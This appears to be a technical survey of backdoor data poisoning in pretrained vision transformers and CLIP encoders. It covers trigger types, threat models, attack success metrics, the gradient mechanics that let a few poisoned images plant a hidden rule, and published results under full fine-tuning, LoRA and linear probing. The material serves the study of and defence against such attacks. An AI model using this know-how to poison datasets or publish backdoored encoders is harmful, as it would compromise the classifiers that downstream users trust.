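# Backdoor data poisoning of pretrained vision transformers and CLIP encoders

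## Pretrained image encoders, linear heads and backdoors

People who need an image classifier usually start from a pretrained encoder instead of training a model from scratch. The encoder is a neural network, already trained on a very large collection of images, that turns any picture into a list of several hundred numbers called a feature vector. They add a linear head, a single layer that converts the feature vector into one score per class, and train the result on a much smaller set of their own labelled images.

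Backdoor data poisoning is an attack on this process. The attacker adds a few altered images to the training data, so that the network learns its real task but also learns to output the attacker's chosen class whenever a certain pattern appears in an image. It classifies other images normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a US street sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

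### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The encoders in this literature come in two main designs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, the vision transformer (ViT). It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. An image of the usual size, 224 × 224 pixels, gives 196 patches when $P = 16$. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of fixed length $D$, called the patch token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts a CLS token, which represents no part of the image, at the front of the sequence. Model names give the model size and patch width. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches ($D = 768$, 12 layers, 86 million parameters), while ViT-B/32 uses 32-pixel patches and so has only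 49 patch tokens for a 224 × 224 image.

Up to this point no patch has had any contact with another. Self-attention provides it. In each layer, learned matrices compute three vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = A\,v,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ is a set of weights that add up to one. They fix how much of every token's value goes into the update of token $i$, and the weight is large where the query of token $i$ matches the other token's key. ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, or heads, side by side in each layer (unrelated to the linear head, despite the name) and merges their outputs. A small two-layer network then processes each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the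 token instead of replacing it, so each token is a running sum that passes through the whole network. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, call this sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, only the CLS token goes on to the linear head. It starts out identical for every image, so everything it holds about a particular picture has reached it through attention. A trigger in the corner of an image has to take the same route if it is to change the classification. (Not every vision transformer works this way. Swin, a popular variant, has no CLS token.)

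A convolutional network (CNN) builds its feature vector from local pieces. Each unit applies a filter, a small grid of learned weights, to a small region of the layer below. All units in a channel share the same filter, so the channel maps where one kind of pattern occurs. A CNN needs many layers to combine information from opposite corners of the image. A ViT can do this in its first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads already cover most of the image in the lowest layers. However, a ViT has to learn from data the spatial relations that are built into a CNN. When pretrained on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the large ViTs in their study did worse than comparable ResNets, the standard family of CNNs, and outperformed them only with far larger pretraining sets. Few users have that much data, which is one reason they download encoders.

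### CLIP, and three ways to get a classifier out of it

CLIP is a method for training an encoder without class labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Both produce vectors in the same space. From a batch of $B$ pairs, with image vectors $I_j$ and caption vectors $C_j$ scaled to length one, training minimises

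$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j, C_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle I_j, C_k\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle I_j, C_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle I_k, C_j\rangle/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image from the whole batch, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The learned parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates matching pairs from similar but mismatched ones. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, the task is hard enough that the image encoder has to learn a lot about what images contain.

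The simplest way to turn CLIP into a classifier requires no training images. The user writes a prompt such as "A photo of a dog." for each class, runs the prompts through the text encoder, and assigns each image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way.

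Linear probing trains only the head on labelled images and keeps the encoder frozen. For ten classes on ViT-Base, the head has 7,680 weights and ten biases. Linear probing raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 85.4%. Full fine-tuning also trains the encoder, for a total of 86 million parameters, and gives a more accurate classifier on most datasets. Radford and colleagues still preferred linear probing for evaluation because fine-tuning can hide poor pretrained features by repairing them. This difference matters for backdoors because fine-tuning can create new features, including a detector for the attacker's pattern, whereas a head on a frozen encoder can only reweight existing ones.

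Some experiments fall between these cases. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained only CLIP's image encoder and froze the text encoder, which supplies the class weights. This is the reverse of linear probing, which trains the class weights on top of a frozen image encoder.

### Scoring a backdoor

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The target class is the label the attacker wants for every image that contains the trigger. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training images that are poisoned.

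Two test scores describe the outcome. Clean accuracy (CA) is accuracy on test images without the trigger. For the attack success rate (ASR), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the definition

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $y$ is the true class of image $x$.

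Suppose a training set has 10,000 images in ten classes of vehicle. The attacker picks 100 images of vehicles other than buses, pastes a small yellow square into a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bus", so the poisoning rate is 1%. The test set has 2,000 images, 200 per class. Without the square, the trained classifier gets 1,900 of them right, so CA is 95%. The tester then pastes the square onto the 1,800 test images that do not show a bus, and the classifier labels 1,764 of them "bus", so ASR is 98%. The 200 real buses are excluded because "bus" is their correct label; if they were included, an accurate classifier with no backdoor would still score about 10%.

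Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned 3% of the CIFAR-100 training images with a small square. Their CLIP ViT-B/32 classifier then had a clean accuracy of 88.8% and an attack success rate of 99.96%.

ASR figures from different papers are not always comparable because the papers measure success differently. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counted a success only if the face recogniser gave the target a probability above 0.85. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) measured ASR only on images from the source class that the attacker wanted misclassified as the target, and averaged it over ten source-target pairs.

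### Triggers and labels

A patch trigger covers a small area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The BadNets sticker is one example, and researchers still call simple square triggers "BadNets" triggers. Subramanya and colleagues used 30 × 30 pixel squares on ImageNet pictures. A square of that size overlaps between four and nine of the 196 patches in a ViT-B/16, depending on its position.

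A blended trigger spreads over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern $p$, in one case a Hello Kitty cartoon and in another random noise, into an image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, x.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$ every pixel takes a fifth of its value from the pattern. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training images, which makes it harder for a person to notice, and a stronger one at test time, which makes the attack more likely to work.

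A warping trigger slightly distorts the image instead of adding a pattern to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) drew random shifts for a coarse grid of points (4 × 4 in their experiments), interpolated them smoothly over the whole image, and moved the pixels accordingly, using the same warp for every image. In their test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped images fooled people, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch.

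In WaNet, the attacker controls the training as well as the data. Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained on warped images alone tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself, so they added a "noise mode", which also trains the network on randomly perturbed warps with correct labels. A study that only adds warped, relabelled images to someone else's dataset therefore uses WaNet's trigger without reproducing the full attack.

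The bus example is dirty-label poisoning, where the poisoned images have wrong labels. Anyone who looks at a car labelled "bus" can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning every poisoned image keeps its correct label, which makes the attack much harder. Turner and colleagues first tried adding the trigger to images from the target class, but this failed. Even at 25% poisoning (which on a ten-class dataset can only mean a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of all images), only one class exceeded 50% ASR. They attribute this to the network already being able to classify these images by their content, so that it doesn't need the trigger. Their attacks worked once they had altered the images slightly to make the content harder to classify than the trigger was to learn.

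### Where the attacker gets in

In one threat model, the user fine-tunes a clean encoder on poisoned data. The attacker may be an insider on the team that collects the data, as in Chen and colleagues' scenario, or may post images on the web and wait for the user to download them, as in Subramanya and colleagues'. The attacker supplies images and, in dirty-label attacks, their labels, but has no control over the training process. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know the model's architecture or the rest of the training set.

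In the other threat model, the encoder was compromised before the user downloaded it. Gu and colleagues described this case in 2017, and it has become more pressing now that encoders are too expensive for most users to train. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can publish a backdoored encoder or poison the web data on which someone else will train one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who downloads a model from a platform such as Hugging Face and tries to clean it before fine-tuning, but whose model may still keep traces of the backdoor.

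An encoder without a head has no classes, so the attacker's chosen output is a region of feature space. BadEncoder, an attack that Huang and colleagues summarise, trains the encoder to give triggered images feature vectors close to those of the attacker's target samples. The backdoor produces a wrong label only when a user trains a head that assigns that region to a class.

The same training run can represent an attacker who only poisons the data or one who releases a poisoned model. Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned a fine-tuning set and assumed the attacker would release the finished model to unsuspecting users. Their attack scores still measure how poisoned fine-tuning data affect a CLIP encoder.

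### Two meanings of "surviving fine-tuning"

A claim that a backdoor survives fine-tuning can mean two quite different things.

A few poisoned images can keep their effect among many clean ones in the same training run. In the bus example, the 9,900 clean images don't cancel the effect of the 100 poisoned ones, because no clean image contains the yellow square. The network can fit both groups at once, and every pass through the data reinforces the hidden rule.

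It can also mean that an inherited backdoor, already in the encoder when the user begins, survives later training on clean data. No training image contains the trigger, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes the rule. Whether the backdoor lasts depends on how much training changes the weights that carry it, and linear probing doesn't change the encoder's weights at all. Gu and colleagues gave an early example: they retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. That figure measures lost accuracy rather than ASR, so it doesn't show whether the trigger still led to one chosen class.

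An attack success rate (ASR) of 99% after training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data does not show whether clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor from a downloaded encoder.

### Which encoder is behind the name "CLIP"

Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models, five with convolutional ResNet image encoders and three with vision transformers. Much of the best-known work on CLIP backdoors used ResNets. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) and *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) both used CLIP's default ResNet-50 in their experiments. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues also pretrained their models with a ResNet-50 in *CleanCLIP* (2023). *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) covers both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, but the 0.01% poisoning rate it cites from earlier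 work as sufficient for a patch trigger comes from experiments on a ResNet-50.

This doesn't make the results wrong, but a reader who takes "CLIP" to mean "vision transformer" will misapply them. CLIP's ResNets aren't pure CNNs either, since Radford and colleagues gave them a single attention layer at the end to pool the features. The CLIP models that Bansal and colleagues pretrained also used much less data than the original models, about 3 million image-caption pairs instead of 400 million. They reached roughly 19% accuracy on ImageNet from text prompts, compared with 76.2% for the best original model. A CLIP result therefore has to be reported with the name of its image encoder, and preferably with the size of its pretraining set.

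## Poisoning the data while the whole encoder is fine-tuned

In full fine-tuning, the poisoned images can change every weight in the encoder as well as in the linear head.

### The poisoned dataset and its loss

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) describes dirty-label poisoning as replacing an image $x$ and its label $y$ with $(T(x), \eta(y))$, where $T$ adds the trigger and $\eta$ gives the new label. Usually $\eta$ assigns every image the same target class $y_t$.

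Drawing the poisoned images from many classes helps the attacker. If all of them showed cars, the network could learn to respond to the yellow square only when it appears on a car. If they also show trams and tractors, the square is the main feature they share.

Some attacks change labels without altering the images. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the trigger is a concept that certain images already contain, and the attacker relabels those images. The paper's threat model also gives the attacker full control over training, which is more than data poisoning normally assumes.

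The user then trains on everything with the ordinary classification loss. If $C$ is the set of clean images, $P$ the set of poisoned ones, $N$ their total number and $\rho$ the poisoning rate, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in C} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in P} \ell\big(f(T(x_j)), y_t\big)\right] = (1-\rho)\,\bar{L}_C + \rho\,\bar{L}_P .$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and head together, $\bar{L}_C$ and $\bar{L}_P$ are the average losses on the two sets, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the dataset's label. The split into two terms is only for analysis, and the training code handles a single list of labelled images.

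The two terms barely conflict, because no clean image carries the trigger.

### What one training step does

Let $z$ be the encoder's feature vector for an image, $w_k$ the head's weight vector for class $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the classifier gives to that class. For an image with label $u$ in the dataset, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=u]\big)\,z, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_u ,$$

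where $\mathbb{1}[k=u]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Suppose an image of a car with a yellow square is labeled "bus", and the current classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.95 and "bus" 0.05. A gradient step adds a small multiple of $0.95z$ to the "bus" vector and subtracts the same amount from the "car" vector. It also changes the encoder's weights so that $z$ moves in the direction $w_{\text{bus}} - w_{\text{car}}$, again with a factor of 0.95. In a ViT with a CLS token, the gradient passes from the CLS token back through the attention layers to the patch tokens, including those that cover the square.

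One such step has little effect. The vector $z$ describes the car as well as the square, so adding it to the "bus" vector also makes ordinary cars score higher as buses. Training on the clean cars in the dataset then counteracts that part of the change. No clean image counteracts the part of $z$ that comes from the square, so this part accumulates from one poisoned image to the next. The encoder changes in a similar way. The poisoned images come from different classes, but their vectors all have to move towards $w_{\text{bus}}$, and the simplest change that moves them all is to turn the square into a shift in that direction.

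Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the weight changes in a backdoored CLIP encoder split fairly cleanly into a part that affects ordinary images and a part that affects triggered ones, which explains why clean accuracy survives.

### Why a small minority is enough

A pretrained encoder needs little training before it fits most clean images, whereas the poisoned images have labels that contradict their content. Define the error on an image as one minus the probability of its dataset label, which is the factor 0.95 in the example above. If the average error is 0.05 on clean images and 0.95 on poisoned ones, each poisoned image counts as much as 19 clean ones, and the poisoned share of the total error is

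$$S(\rho) = \frac{0.95\,\rho}{0.95\,\rho + 0.05\,(1-\rho)} .$$

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images' share of the total error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Poisoned images at a 0.1% rate contribute only about 2% of the total error, but that share can still matter because their gradients largely agree, while gradients from clean images point in many directions and partly cancel. If a dataset of 10,000 images contains ten poisoned ones whose gradients point in exactly the same direction, their combined strength is 9.5. If the gradients from the 9,990 clean images point in random directions, their combined strength is only about $0.05 \times \sqrt{9990} \approx 5$. Real gradients fit neither assumption exactly, so the calculation doesn't show that ten images will work.

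The example also describes only one moment of training, and clean errors start higher than 0.05. A new linear head has random weights and at first gets most images wrong. Even the CLIP classifiers of Abdelraheem and colleagues, which took their class weights from text, were only about 60% accurate before fine-tuning. At a 3% poisoning rate, an average clean error of 0.40 would leave the poisoned images with 7% of the total error. If the clean error fell to 0.05 before the network had learned the trigger, their share would rise to 37%. Once the network has learned the trigger, the poisoned errors shrink too and the share drops again. The optimiser also matters. AdamW, a common choice for transformers, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a step is not simply proportional to the error. The example doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because their labels agree with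 the images and the errors may be small from the start.

Measurements from real training runs mostly fit this account. *BackdoorBench* (2024) measured much larger gradients on poisoned images than on clean ones at every poisoning rate tested, especially in early epochs. It suggests that the poisoned updates also point in more similar directions, since they all lead to one class. *DLP* (2024) found that training accuracy was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones early in training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) added a "shortcut" branch to a network and tracked the gradients in both branches for six epochs under eight attacks. The branches started out equal, but on poisoned images the shortcut's gradient grew to more than 20 times the other branch's for BadNets and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks. On clean images the ratio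 stayed near one. The paper attributes this difference to the consistency of the poisoned gradients. However, both branches started from random weights, so the result is weaker evidence about a pretrained encoder.

Models often learn backdoors quickly, but an attack can succeed without fast learning. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean images when the trigger was a BadNets patch, yet the attack still ended with a high success rate.

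Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to fine-tuning. They first trained a ResNet-18 on the clean part of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with ten poisoned images mixed in. They then switched to all of the roughly 5,000 poisoned images plus a tenth of the clean ones. The network quickly learned the backdoor without a significant loss of clean accuracy, so having learned the real task first gave it no protection. However, about half of the images in the second stage were poisoned, so the experiment doesn't show that a small minority would have been enough.

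### A CLIP encoder with a trained head

Zhu and colleagues also attacked a pretrained vision transformer by adding a linear head to CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder and fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. Their paper is about a method for removing backdoors, but the scores before any defence show how well the poisoning worked. The poisoning rate was 10% for most attacks, though their appendix gives much lower rates for the two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus.

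| Attack | Trigger and labels | Poisoned images | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 5,000 | 95.20% | 96.98% |
| Blended | faint pattern over the whole image | 5,000 | 95.32% | 100.00% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 5,000 | 94.16% | 98.30% |
| Refool | artificial reflection, as if seen through glass | 5,000 | 95.60% | 96.90% |
| IAD | a different generated pattern for each image | 5,000 | 95.34% | 99.24% |
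| ISSBA | an invisible change computed for each image | 5,000 | 95.04% | 81.70% |
| SIG | faint wave-like stripes; correct labels | 1,250 | 94.83% | 98.66% |
| Narcissus | optimised noise; correct labels | 25 | 95.48% | 61.40% |
| Adap-Blend | blended trigger, weaker in training; some correct labels | 5,000 | 95.43% | 64.90% |
| Adap-Patch | patch trigger, weaker in training; some correct labels | 5,000 | 95.34% | 55.70% |

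Clean accuracy averages 95.17% and varies by less than 1.5 points, so it does not reveal which attack succeeded. Zhu and colleagues list no ViT fine-tuned on clean data alone, so the exact drop in clean accuracy from poisoning is unknown. They also leave out the ViT's learning rate and how they chose the images to poison.

The conventional dirty-label triggers worked almost every time, whether they covered a corner of the image or all of it. This is unsurprising with so much poisoned data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the attacker added about that many mislabeled images to the target class.

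Narcissus poisoned far fewer images, only 25 (0.05% of the training set), and kept their correct labels, so the network had little need to use the trigger. Correct labels can't be the whole explanation, because SIG also keeps them and reached 98.66%, though with 50 times as many poisoned images. The kind of trigger evidently matters too, since SIG poisoned a quarter of the target class, the same share at which Turner and colleagues' plain clean-label patch mostly failed. The short training run may also have contributed. In ten epochs the network trained on each of the 25 images only ten times, whereas Narcissus reached 99.78% on a ResNet-18 that Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs.

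The two "Adap" attacks sacrifice some success to be harder to detect. Many defences look for poisoned images by checking whether their feature vectors form a separate cluster. To prevent this, the attacker leaves the correct labels on some of the triggered images. A triggered car still labelled "car" trains the network not to link the trigger to the target class. If the network can't tell the correctly labelled triggered images from the mislabelled ones, its loss is lowest when the probability it gives the target class equals the fraction of triggered images with the target label, rather than 100%. The attacker also uses a weaker trigger in the training images than at test time. The network learns less from the weaker trigger, but the full-strength trigger makes up for some of this at test time.

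With an ASR of 55.70%, the attacker could still redirect more than half of the triggered images on a classifier that looks about 95% accurate. This ASR is low only compared with the others in the table.

### When the class weights cannot move

Abdelraheem and colleagues also fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder, but they took the class weights from CLIP's text encoder and kept them fixed. Freezing the text encoder is common practice. According to *BadMerging* (2024), training it as well brings no benefit, requires more computation and weakens the model's ability to classify images into arbitrary new classes.

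With fixed class weights, the first of the two gradients above no longer applies. Training can't lower the poisoned loss by moving the "orange" vector towards the trigger, so it has to change the encoder to map triggered images closer to real oranges. The backdoor is therefore entirely in the encoder's weights.

This restriction hardly hindered the attack. Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training images in CIFAR-100, SUN397 (which covers 397 kinds of scene), and a 45,000-image sample of ImageNet-1K.

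| | SUN397 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | river | orange | orange |
| Training images | 15,865 | 43,000 | 45,000 |
| Poisoned images (3%) | about 476 | 1,290 | 1,350 |
| Epochs | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| CA before fine-tuning | 61.46% | 62.46% | 59.58% |
| CA after, across the three triggers | 74.4–74.7% | 88.7–88.8% | 67.2–67.6% |
| ASR, patch trigger | 91.40% | 99.96% | 93.56% |
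| ASR, blended trigger | 99.92% | 99.98% | 99.91% |
| ASR, warping trigger | 99.62% | 99.72% | 99.86% |

They used AdamW with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 128 images, about four of which were poisoned on average. Each run lasted roughly 1,700 to 3,500 weight updates. Small weight changes over a short run were evidently enough to install the rule.

These datasets have many classes, and the poisoned images all went into one, so even a 3% poisoning rate left that class with more false images than real ones. The ImageNet sample has about 45 images per class, so false oranges outnumbered real ones by about 30 to 1. On SUN397, false rivers outnumbered real ones by about 12 to 1, and on CIFAR-100 the ratio was 3 to 1. A user who counted the labels would have noticed the excess in all three datasets.

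The patch was a 16 × 16 square of random noise, covering about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image. Its position was random, so the encoder had to recognise it anywhere in the picture, which may be why the attack fell short of 95% on SUN397 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide before enlargement and contain little fine detail, so sharp noise probably stands out more in them.

The warping result should be read cautiously because Abdelraheem and colleagues changed WaNet's method. They used a control point for every pixel instead of Nguyen and Tran's 4 × 4 grid, and they left out the noise mode. Without the coarse grid, the shifts no longer vary smoothly across the image, so the encoder probably learned to detect a fine jitter, which is easier than recognising WaNet's smooth warp.

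Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that the result doesn't depend on this exact setup. One used a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without captions. After the model was fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-100, the ASR was above 99% with all three triggers, so the weakness doesn't come from CLIP's link between images and text.

In the other experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders on 500,000 image-caption pairs. They picked 1,500 pairs at random (0.3%), added the trigger to the images and gave them captions containing the word "banana". They then tested the model as a text-prompt classifier on ImageNet. After ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the ViT-B/32 model had an ASR of 84.48% with the patch, 99.67% with the blended trigger and 93.12% with the warp. The larger ViT-L/14 had an ASR above 99.7% with all three triggers.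 The smaller model's clean accuracy fell from 63.34% to between 61.3% and 61.7%.

### Training only a small part of the model

Many users now avoid full fine-tuning because of its cost. The most popular substitute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin and share an inner dimension $r$, called the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r = 8$, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in the full matrix.

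Whether LoRA protects against poisoned data is unsettled, and the direct evidence comes from language models. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-large, using a short string of characters as the trigger. LoRA resisted the backdoor better, by up to 30% on some tasks, but did no better on one of the six. The advantage shrank as the rank rose. They argue theoretically that a low-rank correction leaves fewer directions in which training can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. However, LoRA was more easily harmed by randomly wrong labels.

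A low-rank update may still be enough to plant a backdoor, because a backdoor is a simple rule. Shifting inputs that contain one pattern towards one class may need very few directions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports this view with its finding that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors into LoRA adapters for language models.

The nearest evidence for vision transformers is indirect. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on poisoned data with a trigger designed to survive model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. After the poisoned model was merged with five clean models, the ASR was 98.56% when the attacker had used full fine-tuning, but 46.78% with LoRA at rank 4 and 58.62% at rank 16.

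These figures don't show that LoRA resists poisoning, because merging dilutes every model's weight changes and LoRA's were small to begin with. Full fine-tuning had moved the weights a distance of 129 from the pretrained ones, while LoRA had moved them between 4 and 8. When Yin and colleagues amplified the difference between a poisoned and a clean LoRA model before merging, the ASR on CIFAR-100 rose above 98%. The LoRA update had evidently contained a working backdoor that was too weak to remain effective after averaging.

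Prompt tuning changes even less: it freezes both CLIP encoders and learns a few vectors that replace words in the class prompts. In a variant called CoCoOp, a small extra network also adjusts the prompts for each image using its features. If the frozen encoder's features contain any trace of a trigger, this network can learn to shift the class vectors whenever the trace appears. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which proposes a detector for such models, adapted blended and warping triggers to CoCoOp by poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning images. It also included an attack designed for prompt tuning, in which the attacker optimises the trigger and the extra network together. This attack requires control over the training run, so it is closer to publishing a compromised model than to poisoning someone else's dataset.

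## Poisoning the data when only the linear head is trained

In linear probing, the user never trains the encoder. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a frozen encoder as the typical way to deploy CLIP.

Poisoned images can't change a frozen encoder, so the attacker can exploit only the changes that the trigger already makes to the encoder's output. If a photo of a car gets the same feature vector with or without a yellow square, no number of poisoned images will make the square work as a backdoor trigger on that photo.

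### The feature shift

Let $z(x)$ be the frozen encoder's feature vector for image $x$, and let $T$ add the trigger. The trigger moves the features by

$$d = z(T(x)) - z(x).$$

The head gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot z + c_k$, where $w_k$ is its weight vector and $c_k$ its bias. On the clean image, the true class beats the target class by the clean margin

$$m = (w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{target}})\cdot z(x) + c_{\text{true}} - c_{\text{target}}.$$

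Adding the trigger raises the target's score relative to the true class by $(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{true}})\cdot d$. The target class overtakes the true one when

$$(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{true}})\cdot d > m .$$

It also has to beat every other class, which gives the same kind of condition for each of them.

The attacker influences the weights on the left through the poisoned images. Suppose a car with a yellow square has the label "bus". From the gradient in the previous section, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the difference between the two weight vectors by

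$$\Delta(w_{\text{bus}} - w_{\text{car}}) = \eta\,(1 - p_{\text{bus}} + p_{\text{car}})\,(z + d),$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of the car without the square. As in full fine-tuning, clean cars counteract the $z$ part, while the $d$ part builds up if clean images have no component along $d$.

The gain in the target's score grows with $\lVert d \rVert^2$, at least early in training, because a longer shift adds more weight along $d$ at every step and also moves the triggered image further along $d$ at test time.

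In a real encoder, the feature shift $d$ caused by the trigger varies from image to image. The head has one weight vector per class, so it can learn only the part of $d$ that many triggered images share. If the trigger shifts every image in a different direction, the poisoned images are little more than mislabeled training examples.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers. All clean buses are at $(1, 0)$ and all clean cars at $(-1, 0)$. The trigger adds $(0, s)$, so a triggered car is at $(-1, s)$. The attacker labels some triggered cars "bus".

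With two classes, only the difference between the weight vectors matters. Call it $(a, b)$ and leave out the bias. The head answers "bus" when the dot product with the features is positive. A clean car scores $-a$ and a triggered car $-a + bs$, so the backdoor works when $bs > a$. With poisoning rate $\rho$ and weight decay $\lambda$, which penalises large weights, the training loss is

$$L = (1-\rho)\ln(1+e^{-a}) + \rho\ln(1+e^{a-bs}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

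If $s = 1$, the head needs slightly more weight on the trigger than on the content. If $s = 0.1$, it needs more than ten times as much weight on the trigger as on the content. Without weight decay, training eventually reaches the required weights for any $s$ above zero, because a straight line can separate the triggered cars from the clean ones, but this may take a very long time.

With weight decay there is a limit. Setting both derivatives of $L$ to zero and putting $bs = a$ gives the largest $\lambda$ at which the backdoor can still form:

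$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\rho s^2}{2\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad q = \frac{\rho(1+s^2)}{2(1-\rho)} .$$

The table assumes gradient descent on the whole dataset from zero weights, with a learning rate of 1. The step counts are for training without weight decay.

| Shift $s$ | Poisoning rate | Steps until the backdoor works | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | about 66,000 | 0.0000095 |
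| 0.1 | 10% | about 4,000 | 0.00018 |
| 1 | 1% | about 630 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 10% | about 40 | 0.024 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, making the shift ten times as long cuts the training time by a factor of about 100. Poisoning ten times as many images also cuts it, but by less. A user who stops training after 1,000 steps would get a working backdoor in the two cases with $s = 1$, and clean accuracy would be 100% in all four cases.

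The example makes the attack look easier than it is, because real clean images also vary along the direction of $d$. If some ordinary cars are at $(-1, 0.1)$, a trigger with $s = 0.1$ moves other cars to the same point, and the head can't classify the triggered cars as buses without misclassifying the ordinary ones. In practice, the attack depends on the length of the shift compared with the natural spread of clean images in that direction.

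### Poisoned heads on real encoders

In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues tested these factors on real features. They used AlexNet, an early CNN, as a frozen encoder and trained simple classifiers on pairs of classes such as airplane and frog, with 1,500 training images per pair. They gradually raised the weight on the poisoned images' loss from 0 to 1 and measured how quickly the loss on triggered test images fell.

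It fell faster with more poisoned images, with a larger or more visible trigger, and with weaker regularisation (penalties such as weight decay). The weights of the linear classifiers also grew as they learned the backdoor, as the example predicts. Cinà and colleagues found settings at which a classifier was accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was stronger. They varied training length only for fine-tuned ResNets, so their results don't test that part of the example on a frozen encoder.

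Their attack had to swap the two classes, which required a separate trigger for each class. If a trigger produces the same shift $d$ in every image, it changes a linear head's score difference by the same amount every time. It can therefore turn airplanes into frogs or frogs into airplanes, but not both.

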